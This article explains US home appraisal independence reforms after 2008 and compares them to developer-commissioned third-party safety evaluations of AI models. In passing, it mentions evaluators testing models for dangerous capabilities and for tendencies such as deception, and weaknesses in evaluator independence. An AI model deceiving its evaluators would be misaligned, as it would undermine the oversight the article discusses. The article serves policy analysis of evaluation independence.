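# Home appraisal independence reforms and what they teach about paid AI safety evaluations

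## Why an evaluator paid by an interested client may not be independent

From 2009, US authorities brought in home appraisal independence reforms, which were meant to stop mortgage lenders and brokers from influencing the people who value homes for them. The reforms included the Home Valuation Code of Conduct of 2009 (the Code) and a federal law the year after. An appraisal is a licensed or certified appraiser's written opinion of a property's market value, which lenders use to decide how much they can safely lend. Fannie Mae's *Definition of Market Value* (2025) defines that value as the "most probable price" the property should bring in an open market. Before the reforms, the person who ordered the appraisal was often paid only if the loan went through, or paid more if it did, and some appraisers reported pressure to produce a higher number.

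AI developers similarly hire outside organisations to test their models for dangers, and they have a large stake in the results. The appraisal reforms are a useful precedent because they changed the rules for a very large market, and economists then measured the effects.

### One purchase, from agreed price to loan sale

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a contract price of $300,000 for a house. The buyer has $30,000 and needs to borrow the other $270,000. He applies to a lender directly or through a mortgage broker, an independent contractor who brings loans to several lenders. The lender checks his credit, income and assets. It also needs a valuation of the house, because it can sell the house if he stops paying.

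That valuation is usually an appraisal. In GAO's *Residential Appraisals* (2011), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, five of the largest lenders reported obtaining one for 98% of the purchase mortgages they made in 2009 and 2010. (The rules in Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2026) now let lenders skip the appraisal on some loans.)

The lender orders the appraisal and chooses the appraiser, or hires a firm to do so. Before the Code, a broker could often choose the appraiser. The buyer pays the fee, as Fannie Mae (2016) notes, but has no say in who gets the job. For independence, who gives the instructions matters more than who pays. The commissioning party is whoever orders an evaluation and wants a particular result, which here means the lender or the broker.

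The appraiser receives the contract, so they know the price before starting work. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) sets out the four steps that follow. The appraiser describes the property, finds recent sales of similar homes nearby, adjusts those sale prices for differences from the house in question, and weighs the adjusted prices to reach one figure. The adjusted prices rarely match, but the appraiser must report an exact dollar value even when the honest range is wide. The choice of comparable sales, the adjustments and the weights all leave room for judgement.

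If the appraised value is high enough, the lender makes the loan. It may then sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to keep mortgage money flowing. Their regulator, FHFA, explains in *About Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac* that they either hold the mortgages they buy or package them into mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors out of homeowners' repayments. The lender uses the cash from the sale to make more loans. GAO reports that the two companies' share of the market fell from about half in 2003 to about a third in 2006, then rose above 60% in 2009 and 2010. Their purchasing rules therefore reach most lenders.

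If the appraisal was too high and the buyer later defaults, the sale of the house may not cover the debt. By then, the lender that ordered the appraisal has already collected its fee. The buyer loses his down payment, and on a loan this large relative to the house, a mortgage insurer covers part of what remains. Whoever holds the credit risk bears the rest. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep that risk on the loans they buy and guarantee investors their principal and interest (Getter 2021, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*).

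### What a low appraisal costs

Lenders measure the risk of a loan by the loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the home's value. For a purchase, Fannie Mae's *Loan-to-Value (LTV) Ratios* (2022) defines the value as the lower of the sales price and the appraised value. Suppose the lender's limit for this loan is 90%. The buyer's $270,000 loan is exactly 90% of $300,000, so any appraisal below $300,000 would put it over the limit.

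| Appraised value | Value used in the ratio | Largest loan at 90% | Cash the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $315,000 | $300,000 | $270,000 | $30,000 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | $270,000 | $30,000 |
| $285,000 | $285,000 | $256,500 | $43,500 |

An appraisal $15,000 above the price doesn't change the largest loan the buyer can get, but one $15,000 below it cuts that loan to $256,500 and leaves him $13,500 short. He can find the extra cash, ask the seller to lower the price, or walk away if the contract allows it. If the lender also offers loans up to 95% of the value, he can keep the $270,000 loan, which is now 94.7% of the value, on worse terms. *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals* (Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues, 2018) describes how the cost of mortgage insurance jumps at set loan-to-value ratios, typically 80%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and how interest rates tend to rise there too. Many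 buyers choose a loan exactly at one of these ratios, so even a slightly low appraisal pushes the loan above that ratio.

Nearly everyone close to the deal would rather avoid a low appraisal. The seller may have to accept less or find another buyer. The estate agents and the loan officer or broker may lose their commissions, and the lender may lose its origination fee and servicing income. However, a low appraisal more often changes the price than ends the sale. Fannie Mae's *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (2016) covers purchases from September 2011 to August 2012, when 8.2% of appraisals came in at least 2% under the contract price. A low appraisal raised the probability that the buyer renegotiated a better price from 8% to 51%. The probability of a delayed or cancelled sale went from 25% to 32%.

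The buyer's interests are more mixed than the other parties'. He wants the house and may lose it if the appraisal is low. But he also learns from a low appraisal that he may be overpaying, and if the seller drops the price to $285,000, he saves $15,000 and still needs only $28,500 in cash. *When Appraisers Go Low, Contracts Go Lower* (Mota, 2020) found that even buyers with no shortage of money used a low appraisal to bargain, so the information is valuable to them apart from the loan limit. However, the buyer is the only party in the deal who pays for the appraisal without controlling it.

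### Why the lender may tolerate a high number

A lender has a reason to want accuracy, since an overvalued house is poor security. Against that stands the profit from a completed loan. Calem and colleagues put the two into a small model, in which the appraiser depends on repeat business and so takes on the lender's costs as his own. Let *p* be the contract price, *a* the appraiser's honest estimate and *r* the value he reports, all in logarithms, so that differences read roughly as percentages. When the honest estimate is below the price, the appraiser picks *r* to minimise

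*b*(*p* − *r*) + *d*(*r* − *a*)²

The first term is the expected cost of losing the deal, which grows as the reported value falls further below the price. The second is the extra credit risk from overstating the value. The best choice is *r* = *a* + *b*/(2*d*), capped at the contract price. If the honest estimate is within *b*/(2*d*) of the price, the appraiser reports the price.

In the example, the honest estimate of $285,000 is about 5% below the price. If *b*/2*d* is 6%, the appraiser reports $300,000 and the loan goes ahead. If it is 2%, he reports about $291,000. These percentages are illustrative. A lender that sells its loans and expects someone else to absorb the losses puts less weight on credit risk, which makes *d* smaller and the tolerable overstatement larger.

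Calem and colleagues would dispute that last step. They argue that a lender pays for extra risk even on loans it means to sell, because the purchaser sees the appraised value and demands compensation. This is true when the appraisal is honest, but when it is inflated, the purchaser sees a $300,000 value and a 90% loan, with no sign of the extra risk. The sale contract is a stronger restraint because it binds lenders to promises to Fannie Mae about the property's value, although Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties on Property Value* (2023) grants relief from enforcement of some of those promises on qualifying loans. So a lender that sells its loans still cares about accuracy, but less than one that keeps them.

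A lender that keeps every loan it makes can still have a conflict of interest with its own staff. GAO points out that loan production staff, the employees who originate loans, often earn a commission on each one. They gain when the loan closes, but their employer bears the loss if the borrower defaults years later.

The model also accounts for a pattern called contract price confirmation. In the national sample that Calem and colleagues studied, fewer than 10% of appraisals fell below the contract price and about 30% matched it exactly. Some of those matches must be honest, and the economists present their mechanism as one plausible explanation among others. But someone relying on a $300,000 appraisal can't tell from the figure whether the appraiser reached it honestly or stretched to match the price.

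### Capture, bribery and honest error

An evaluator is captured when its findings shift towards what the commissioning party wants. Unlike bribery, capture does not require an explicit agreement on a particular result. Murray (2010), in *Issues in Appraisal Regulation*, writes that interested parties can get values inflated "for nothing more than the promise of future business". GAO warns that bias may result even without overt pressure when someone with an interest in the loan selects, retains or pays the appraiser.

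Appraisals can become inflated without any appraiser changing a figure, and a ban on bribes and threats would not prevent this. Suppose a lender uses ten competent appraisers, some cautious by habit and some generous. It keeps sending work to those whose valuations let loans close and gradually stops calling the rest. Its appraisals will soon run high, even though each remaining appraiser believes every number he signs.

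An appraiser who makes honest mistakes will value some houses too high and others too low. One inflated appraisal is therefore weak evidence of capture, and stronger evidence has to come from many appraisals that err in the same direction.

Eriksen and colleagues tested for this kind of bias using 8,533 foreclosed homes that were appraised twice within six months, with no alterations in between. The first appraiser worked for Fannie Mae before there was a buyer, while the second knew the contract price. After adjustment for changes in local prices, the second appraisal was on average 4.2% higher. Random mistakes would have largely cancelled out over so many homes, so the gap is bias. It is harder to say whether the cause is capture. The second appraiser may have wanted to keep a client, or may have been unconsciously influenced by the contract price. Eriksen and colleagues also mention the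 possibility that appraisers confirm the price because doing so takes less effort than disputing it.

### Third-party evaluation of AI models

A third-party evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a developer's safety practices, by an organisation outside the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three uses for these evaluations. Outsiders may check the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning. They may apply their own methods, or they may supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. This last use is closer to consultancy than to an independent check.

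Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In others, experts test safeguards by trying to trick the model into giving help it should refuse. In a compliance audit, evaluators check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and commits the company to protective measures once a model crosses them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that evaluators with access to non-public information mostly tested capabilities and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception. They found much less outside scrutiny of how companies manage risk, partly because the companies' claims were often too vague to verify.

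Developers usually commission the safety evaluations of their own models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, but they too have relied on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part voluntarily, negotiate the terms in confidential contracts and decide how much the evaluator may see. Most evaluators could only send the model questions and read its answers, and they seldom had more than a few weeks. Their funding came from both philanthropy and payments from developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has started to require outside evaluation, but only for developers that sign it and can find a qualified evaluator.

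### The comparison

In both home appraisal and AI evaluation, the party that wants a favourable answer can choose, pay and brief the evaluator. A lender tells the appraiser the contract price, and a developer decides which version of the model the evaluator gets, which documents it sees and how much time it has. A low appraisal can hold up a sale by pushing the loan past a loan-to-value limit, and a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold can oblige the developer to add safeguards before release. In both cases, much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on people who had no part in choosing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues expect the same kind of bias as GAO does, "conscious or unconscious", wherever evaluators compete for contracts from the companies they assess.

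The two trades also differ in ways that could make an appraisal reform useless for AI, or more important. Lenders generally had to obtain an appraisal, whereas most AI developers could decline an evaluation. An appraiser can inspect the house and look up what neighbouring homes sold for, while an AI evaluator depends on the developer for nearly everything worth examining. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people, spread over a handful of organisations, specialise in evaluating the most advanced models. A developer therefore has few evaluators to choose from, and an evaluator has few developers to work for.

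## How lenders and brokers pressured appraisers before 2008

Before 2008, a mortgage broker or loan officer could pressure an appraiser at every stage of an order, and seldom had to make threats. Appraisers usually earned a flat fee whatever value they reported, so most of the pressure came from the broker's or loan officer's ability to choose who got the next order.

### The channels of pressure

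The mildest form of pressure was for lenders to write an estimated value on the appraisal order. Appraisers told the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation that investigated the trade in 2009, that this was common. On a purchase, the appraiser would also see the contract price. In a refinancing, where an owner replaces one loan with another, there is no sale, so the estimate was the only target. Richard Frank, an appraiser in Florida, said that many of his colleagues worked backwards from the estimate, looking for recent sales that would support it. Working backwards was also quicker than starting from the evidence.

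*Testimony of Dennis J. Black* (2010) gives examples of how an appraiser could support a high valuation. Black reviewed other appraisers' reports for Florida's regulators and courts. In one report, the appraiser gave a comparable property's plot as 17,000 square feet when it was 52,707. Hiding the extra land made that property's sale price look like the going rate for a much smaller plot. In another case, a bank told borrowers that they would pay only 90% of the appraised value and so have "instant equity". Black checked 15 of the appraisals and found that the price was exactly 90% of the appraised value in nine and slightly less in the other six.

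Some brokers asked appraisers for a value before ordering an appraisal. Alan Hummel, an executive at a large appraisal firm, called this "dialing for values" in Harney's newspaper column *Appraiser pressure at pandemic proportions*. The broker would phone, mention a sale at $335,000, for example, and ask whether the appraiser could get to that number. Only an appraiser who said yes got the job, so a refusal left no low appraisal on file and nothing for a regulator to find.

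If an appraisal came in too low for the client, the client could ask for a reconsideration of value, sometimes suggesting other sales to compare. This is a legitimate way to correct mistakes, but a lender could use it to wear an appraiser down. Some clients refused to pay. *How Widespread Appraisal Fraud Puts Homeowners at Risk* (Callahan, 2005) quotes a lender's e-mail threatening to stop payment unless the appraiser changed the value "to what I requested". A Wisconsin appraiser told Callahan that clients owed him $30,000 for appraisals that had come in too low.

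Clients also wanted appraisers to leave out defects, since a needed repair can delay a loan too. In *Ending Mortgage Abuse*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Hummel (2007) read out a message from a broker who was upset that a report mentioned decayed porch flooring. The broker asked, "What if it was covered with a rug?"

Appraisers had more to fear from losing future work than from an unpaid bill. In 2004, Mike Tipton valued a new house in Fort Myers, Florida, at $237,000, below the $245,000 estimate on the order. The lender sent him other sales to consider, but he refused to change his report. He told the Center for Public Integrity that he never got another job for that lender, though he couldn't prove why. eAppraiseIT, the company that had passed him the order, declined to comment.

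An appraiser could also lose work for speaking out. Gary Crabtree, an appraiser in Bakersfield, California, exposed mortgage fraud in a local newspaper in April 2007. Lenders supplied 72% of his assignments in 2005 and 2006 but only 36% in 2007, according to *Statement of Gary T. Crabtree* (Crabtree, 2010), submitted to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Home sales in Bakersfield fell by 41% in 2007, so lenders would have had less work to give him anyway.

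Many lenders kept lists of appraisers whose work they would not accept. Hummel did not object to listing firms for poor work, but he did object to listing an appraiser only for missing a predetermined value. Outsiders could not easily tell which kind of list a lender kept. The online lender Amerisave had nearly 12,000 names on its list, including a man who said he had never worked for the company. A lawsuit alleged that Countrywide, then the largest independent mortgage lender, had blacklisted more than 2,000 appraisers, some for refusing to inflate values. An appraiser on such a list could lose far more than one client, because a broker who might send a loan to Countrywide had no use for an appraiser whom Countrywide would reject.

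A list of preferred appraisers had the same effect, but it involved no accusation against the appraisers left off and gave them no decision to appeal. Crabtree noticed that when large estate agencies in Bakersfield opened their own mortgage companies, each seemed to have its own group of "favorite" appraisers.

### The rules already in force

Most of these practices violated rules that had existed for years. After bad appraisals contributed to the savings and loan failures of the 1980s, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989. It required appraisers to hold a state licence or certificate to value property for many loans by federally regulated lenders. The Act assigned licensing and discipline to the states and created a federal body, the Appraisal Subcommittee, to monitor them.

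The 1989 law also gave legal force to the profession's own rules, the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice. These require appraisers to work with "impartiality, objectivity, and independence" and forbid fees that depend on reporting a predetermined value. New York and other states wrote similar bans into law.

Federal bank regulators added rules for lenders. Hummel describes the main one as a firewall that bars the person who makes the final decision on a loan from also ordering and reviewing the appraisal. The regulators issued a joint statement on appraisal independence in 2003, after their examiners found problems, and answered lenders' questions about it in 2005.

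The ban on contingent fees did not cover future orders, which mattered more than the fee for any one job. A broker could follow the rule by paying the same $350 for every appraisal, whatever the result, and still punish an appraiser for an unwelcome result by sending the next fifty orders to someone else.

The professional standards also applied only to appraisers, not to the people pressuring them. Hummel counted only eight states with laws against pressuring appraisers in mid-2007, three of which had passed them within the previous year. The Center for Public Integrity counted at least 20 in 2009, though the offence was often a misdemeanour punishable only by a fine.

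The firewall covered banks and other federally regulated lenders, but not brokers or independent mortgage companies. According to Callahan, brokers originated up to 70% of mortgages by some estimates, and many states didn't license them. Many smaller loans were also exempt from the 1989 law's requirements because, as Crabtree points out, regulators in 1994 exempted transactions under $250,000. The typical home in Bakersfield sold for $210,000, below that threshold, even after prices rose 35% in 2004.

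Enforcement was weak even where the rules applied. Callahan reports that state agencies overseeing appraisers averaged three staff members. The Appraisal Subcommittee audited 23 states in 2006 and found that 14 were slow to resolve complaints or kept inadequate files. At the federal level, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings and loans, found problems with appraisals at the lender IndyMac in 2001 but took no formal action, according to a later audit by the Treasury's inspector general.

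Appraisers also found it hard to complain. Hummel says direct threats usually came by phone, which left no record. Banks, brokers and estate agents answered to different agencies or to none, so an appraiser might not know where to report them. Appraisers who named a client lost that client's business.

State prosecutors forced changes at one large lender. In 2006, Ameriquest paid $325 million to settle an investigation by 49 states into its lending, including claims that it had obtained inflated appraisals. It denied the allegations but agreed to let an automated system, rather than its branches and sales staff, choose appraisers from a panel in each state. The agreement bound only Ameriquest, which closed the following year.

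### When yielding paid

A simple condition shows why an appraiser might give in despite these rules. Yielding to a client pays when

*p* × *n* × *m* × *T* > *q* × *L*

The left side is the profit an appraiser can expect to lose by refusing, where *p* is the added chance of losing the client, *n* is the number of orders that client places in a year, *m* is the profit on each order, and *T* is the number of years the relationship would otherwise last. The right side is the expected penalty for yielding, where *q* is the chance of being caught and punished during those years and *L* is the resulting loss.

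Crabtree's usual fee was between $325 and $400. Suppose an appraiser clears $200 an order after expenses and completes 250 orders a year, for a profit of $50,000. One broker supplies 50 of those orders and would probably keep using him for three more years. Refusing to raise a value adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing that broker, so the expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × 50 × $200 × 3, or $15,000. If yielding carries a 2% chance of losing his licence, and with it six years' profit, its expected cost is 0.02 × $300,000, or $6,000, which is $9,000 less than the cost of refusing. These figures are illustrative, as are the variations below.

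| Situation | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of yielding | Does yielding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $15,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Chance of being caught rises to 6% | $15,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Broker supplies half of all orders | $37,500 | $6,000 | Yes |
| Refusal adds only 10 points to the chance of losing the broker | $3,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Certain to be caught, but the penalty is a 60-day suspension | $15,000 | $8,200 | Yes |

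The penalty in the last row is close to one that was actually imposed. Crabtree documented three cases of mortgage fraud and sent them to prosecutors and regulators. One appraiser had his licence suspended for 60 days and was put on probation for five years. He may also have lost clients because of the probation, but the suspension alone would not have been worse for him than losing a good client.

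Raising *L* has practical limits. A Senate bill in 2007 would have required each appraiser to carry a bond worth at least 1% of the total value of the homes they had appraised the year before. Hummel said that a typical bond would exceed $1.5 million and cost $10,000 to $40,000 a year, and that this would drive many honest appraisers out of the trade.

The condition does not account for conscience, and Hummel maintained that the vast majority of appraisers refused to inflate values. Even if that is true, it would not have protected lenders or buyers if brokers sent most of their orders to the minority who did inflate them. The ban on contingent fees does not appear in the condition because the fee for the current job is the same whether or not the appraiser yields.

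### What appraisers reported

October Research, a publisher of news for the appraisal industry, surveyed appraisers twice about pressure to overstate values. In 2003, 55% of the 500 appraisers it polled in 44 states said they had felt such pressure. Callahan reports that a quarter of the sample felt it on half of their appraisals. In the second survey, published in early 2007, 90% of about 1,200 appraisers said they had felt it.

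In the 2007 survey, 71% of appraisers also named mortgage brokers as responsible for the pressure, 56% named estate agents, 35% named consumers and 33% named lenders. A quarter named appraisal management companies, which take a lender's appraisal orders, assign them to appraisers and keep part of the fee. Harney reports that 68% of appraisers said they had lost a client after refusing to raise a value, and 45% said they had gone unpaid.

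These percentages are less precise than they look. Harney gives a margin of error of 2.8 points, the usual figure for a random sample of that size, but this doesn't account for the possibility that appraisers with a grievance were more likely to respond. Hummel's firm co-sponsored the 2007 survey while he was lobbying for a law against pressure. The question also covered everything from a hopeful phone call to a threat. An appraiser who had felt pressure once in his career could count towards the 90%, even if he had never changed a value.

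The increase from 55% to 90% may still reflect a real change. Hummel attributed it to falling sales, which had made everyone more anxious to save each deal, and to the boom, which had left too many appraisers competing for the work. But the two surveys used different samples, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase was real.

By then, appraisers had been complaining to the government for years. Black's testimony reproduces a petition to the Appraisal Subcommittee. He dates it to December 2000, although Callahan says it began in 1999. The signers accused lenders, brokers and estate agents of withholding work from appraisers who refused to inflate values, guarantee a value in advance or ignore defects in a property. They also complained of unpaid fees and the blacklisting of honest appraisers. About 8,100 people had signed by early 2005, and 11,000 by the time the petition closed.

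Appraisers chose whether to sign the petition, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how common the pressure was. The petition is better evidence of what regulators knew. Years before the crash, when appraisers had no collapse in prices to make excuses for, it described the main ways lenders and brokers pressured them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission cited the petition in its 2011 report. *Two sentences that explain the crisis* (New Economic Perspectives, 2013) treats the passage citing it as proof that lenders, not appraisers, were responsible for the inflated appraisals.

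### What the valuations show

Economists had found signs of the problem even earlier. In *An Empirical Analysis of Property Appraisal and Mortgage Redlining*, Cho and Megbolugbe (1996) compared appraised values with contract prices for more than 600,000 home purchase loans that Fannie Mae acquired in 1993. About 65% of appraisals were above the contract price, 30% were equal to it, and only 5% were below. More than 80% of all appraisals fell between the contract price and 5% above it.

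If appraisers had ignored the contract price, their appraisals would have fallen below it far more often and would rarely have matched it to the dollar. Cho and Megbolugbe suspected that appraisers who wanted repeat business took the agreed price and added a little. But they also warned that their Fannie Mae data included only loans that lenders had made, so it left out any low appraisal that ended a sale or led the lender to refuse the loan.

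This gap in the data can explain part of the pattern. Low appraisals were most common on loans with large down payments. They made up 8.3% of appraisals where the loan was under 75% of the value, against 3.2% where it was over 90%. Appraisers may have inflated values more for buyers with little cash, or those buyers' deals may have collapsed more often after a low appraisal and so be missing from the data. But missing loans can't easily explain the exact matches. Removing low appraisals from a sample makes every other result look more common, but it doesn't create a cluster at one dollar value.

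*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) cites a later study by Chinloy, Cho and Megbolugbe that estimated the average upward bias in purchase appraisals at 2%. Refinancing left more room to inflate appraisals, because every extra dollar of appraised value lets the owner borrow more, while an appraisal above the contract price doesn't increase the loan on a purchase.

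Refinancings have no contract price to compare with the appraisal. Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2012), in *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, instead measured the bias using homes that were refinanced and later sold. Suppose an appraiser values a house at $210,000 for a refinancing, and it later sells for $220,000. If prices for similar homes rose by 10% in between, the house was worth about $200,000 when it was refinanced, and the appraisal was 5% too high. Ding and Nakamura explain that the price growth used for comparison came from other homes that had sold twice.

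The October 2012 draft of *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints* estimated the average appraisal bias at 3.6%, and at 6.5% where owners took out cash and borrowed more than 95% of the home's value. The published version put the average above 5%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method and sample. The bias was larger for loans that came through brokers and for loans near important loan-to-value limits, so it followed the incentives in a way that random error would not be expected to.

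Mortgages with inflated valuations also defaulted more often. Lenders made up for 60% to 90% of the bias by charging higher interest rates, which suggests that many recognised the risk and lent anyway.

Ding and Nakamura cite research by Konstantinos Tzioumis, who found that only a minority of appraisers systematically inflated values on home purchases. This fits with lenders steering work to particular appraisers, but Tzioumis also found that those who inflated values did not get more work afterwards. If that is right, the threat of lost orders can't have been the main cause of the inflation.

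### Competition among appraisers

Conklin, Coulson and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Competition and Appraisal Inflation*. Tzioumis measured how far each appraisal was above the contract price. But a loan officer gains no more from an appraisal $20,000 above the price than from one that matches it, so he has no reason to reward the higher value. He wants an appraiser who avoids appraising below the price.

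They model this as competition among appraisers, who belong to either a favoured or an unfavoured group. Loan officers go to the favoured group first. An appraiser joins or stays in that group by reporting a value at or above the contract price. If his honest estimate is below the price, he can raise it to match, but he loses some self-respect by doing so. If the gap is too wide for him to tolerate, he reports the honest value and ends up in the unfavoured group, where work is harder to find.

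When there are more appraisers for each sale, being in the favoured group matters more, and an appraiser will tolerate a wider gap. In one simulation, a city has 200 appraisers and 50 sales a day. A favoured appraiser will raise his estimate by up to about $2,000, while an unfavoured one, who is more desperate for work, will raise his by up to about $3,800. Both amounts fall as the number of sales rises. Competition raises *p* in the earlier condition because a client with many alternatives is more likely to leave.

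*Competition and Appraisal Inflation* tested the theory on purchase loans from 2003 to 2006 at New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, which lent to people with weak credit. Brokers had arranged 89% of its loans. In the initial sample, 47% of appraisals equalled the contract price and only 2% were below it. The main test used 876 observations from 266 metropolitan areas over those years to see whether appraisals equalled the contract price more often where there was more competition.

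Appraisals matched the sale price more often where appraisers faced more competition, but the effect was modest. On average, 44% of appraisals in an area matched the price. The share was 3.7 percentage points higher where the number of appraisers per sale was one standard deviation higher. A second measure of competition, based on how evenly the work was spread among appraisers, gave a difference of 1.6 points. The effect was stronger where house prices were rising fast. It grew from 2003 to 2005 and was no longer statistically significant in 2006.

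The data came from a single lender, and the most competitive areas may have differed from the others in ways that the study's controls missed. Exact matches are only a rough sign of inflation. Still, the result is consistent with the appraisers' own accounts. It also means that most of the exact matches had some other cause, because areas with little competition also had a great many.

### Washington Mutual and eAppraiseIT

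The most detailed record of pressure on appraisers comes from a November 2007 lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo. He sued eAppraiseIT, one of the country's largest appraisal management companies, and its parent, First American. Cuomo accused them of giving in to Washington Mutual, then the largest US savings and loan. His office said federal law barred it from suing Washington Mutual itself.

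In the spring of 2006, after regulators had become stricter about appraisals, Washington Mutual hired two appraisal management companies, eAppraiseIT and a competitor. eAppraiseIT was supposed to stand between the lender and the appraisers, an arrangement the complaint in *People v First Am. Corp* called "a structural buffer" (quoted by Judge Ciparick, 2011). But Washington Mutual soon became eAppraiseIT's largest client, supplying close to 30% of its business in New York.

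According to the complaint, the lender's loan production staff protested within weeks that values were too low for loans to close. They sent appraisals back for reconsideration, sometimes several times for one property, and named the value they needed. In August 2006, an eAppraiseIT executive described this to the company's president as direct pressure for a higher value without new information. The Los Angeles Times' *Suit alleges appraisal firm hiked values* reports that one valuation rose from $1.6 million to $2.3 million.

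The company resisted at first. In September, a Washington Mutual executive told First American that he would welcome talks about more business "if the appraisal issues are resolved". By December, an eAppraiseIT executive was telling colleagues that the complaints arose because its values were lower than its competitor's. Washington Mutual could easily compare the two firms because they did the same work.

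Reconsiderations were slow and costly for the lender, and Cuomo's office said they also left a paper trail. In February 2007, Washington Mutual demanded that its loan staff choose a panel of "proven" appraisers and that eAppraiseIT assign the work to them, which would make most reconsiderations unnecessary. In *People v First Am. Corp*, an earlier ruling in the same case, Judge Ramos (2009) quotes an e-mail saying that appraisers would keep their place on it "based on how many come in on value". The president of eAppraiseIT wrote to First American that "we have agreed to roll over and just do it".

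One of his fellow executives warned in April that the arrangement would "look like collusion", and the president wrote that the company viewed it as a violation of the rules on influencing appraisers. Washington Mutual's loan staff could now have appraisers removed from the panel. One appraiser who lost his place complained that the lender had pressured him every time his appraisal came in below the value it wanted.

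*NY Attorney General Sues First American And Its Subsidiary* (2007) says that eAppraiseIT earned more than $50 million from about 262,000 appraisals it provided for Washington Mutual between April 2006 and October 2007. Not all of these appraisals were inflated, and Washington Mutual did not demand the "proven" panel of appraisers until about ten months into the relationship.

First American replied that the allegations had "no foundation in fact or law". It said Cuomo had taken a handful of e-mails out of context and the federal regulator had approved the programme. Washington Mutual said inflated appraisals were against its interests and that it used outside firms to keep valuations objective. But the staff who complained to eAppraiseIT worked in loan production, where commissions depended on closing loans.

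The defendants also argued that federal banking law barred states from bringing the case. Ramos rejected this argument in 2009, and New York's highest court did the same in November 2011, four years after the suit began. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

The case went to trial in June 2012. Appraisers testified that their assignments had stopped after years of satisfactory work and they later learned they were no longer on the "proven" list. The state's expert testified that the company's appraisals were generally higher than independent benchmarks suggested. The defendants then settled for $7.8 million, according to the New York Attorney General's *A.G. Schneiderman Secures $7.8 Million Settlement With First American Corporation And Eappraiseit*. Of this, $4 million was penalties and $3.8 million was costs. The company had done some 10,000 appraisals for Washington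 Mutual in New York, so the penalties came to about $400 per appraisal, roughly what Crabtree charged for one.

eAppraiseIT, the firm that yielded, was an intermediary that Washington Mutual said it had hired to keep appraisals objective. It shielded appraisers from the lender only as long as it was willing to risk losing the lender's business. An independent appraiser who refused might lose fifty orders a year, while eAppraiseIT stood to lose well over 100,000. Washington Mutual also didn't have to win over each appraiser separately, because once eAppraiseIT's managers agreed to the "proven" panel, the lender's loan staff could influence who valued homes across the country.

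Cuomo's investigators then subpoenaed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had bought loans from Washington Mutual. In March 2008, both companies agreed to new appraisal rules that became the Code.

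## What the Home Valuation Code of Conduct required and why lenders obeyed it

Cuomo left Washington Mutual out of his lawsuit because of doubts about a state's authority over federally chartered lenders, as Johnson reported in *New York sues appraiser for inflating house values* (2007). Washington Mutual was a federal savings association, and a New York appeals court later ruled that federal regulations overrode state laws affecting how such associations operated (ruling available on Leagle). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought Washington Mutual's loans, had no such protection.

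### From a subpoena to a national rule

On 7 November 2007, six days after announcing the suit against eAppraiseIT, Cuomo said he had subpoenaed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to ALTA's *Fannie, Freddie to Overhaul Appraisals in Cuomo Deal* (2008), he used the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, and asked about the loans they bought and how they checked appraisals.

Securities law gave Cuomo grounds to act against the two companies because they packaged mortgages into bonds for investors. The Center for Public Integrity reports that he wrote to the heads of both, arguing that if the companies had bought loans with fraudulently inflated appraisals and passed them on, they had harmed their own shareholders and the bondholders. He also pressed them publicly, saying in a press release carried by Mondo Visione that they "cannot afford to continue buying Washington Mutual mortgages"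 unless they were sure of the appraisals.

The federal regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), was hostile at first. Its director, James Lockhart, wrote that Cuomo and his staff "may not fully understand" the market for mortgage bonds, and that neither company had an economic reason to knowingly buy a loan with an inflated appraisal, according to HousingWire. Lockhart had a point, since the companies bore the loss when a borrower defaulted. Cuomo answered that anyone who pools loans for sale may also gain from not questioning their value.

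Four months later, Lockhart signed the *Home Value Protection Program and Cooperation Agreement* of 3 March 2008. In it, Fannie Mae promised to adopt a new code for appraisals and, from January 2009, to stop buying single-family mortgages from any lender that did not adopt it. Government-insured loans were exempt. In return, Cuomo ended his investigation of Fannie Mae, which admitted no wrongdoing. Freddie Mac signed a similar agreement.

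Cuomo declined to disclose what his investigators found, even when the Center for Public Integrity asked for the records under New York's freedom of information law. The companies may have feared a strong case, or they may have preferred new rules for lenders to a long investigation of themselves.

### Why refusing to buy worked

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed no new legal powers to impose the Code because each already had a guide setting out which loans it would buy, and lenders warranted that their loans met the conditions. The Code became one more condition, so lenders now had to certify for each loan that they had obtained the appraisal as the Code required.

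A lender that ignored the Code would lose its largest customers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies bought roughly 60% of US home loans, according to Swanson's *Appraisal Reform Accord Reached By NY Attorney General and GSEs*. Murphy (2008) wrote for Congress, in *Regulation of Real Estate Appraisers and the "Cuomo Agreements"*, that because of this the agreement could be seen as "a de facto banking regulation".

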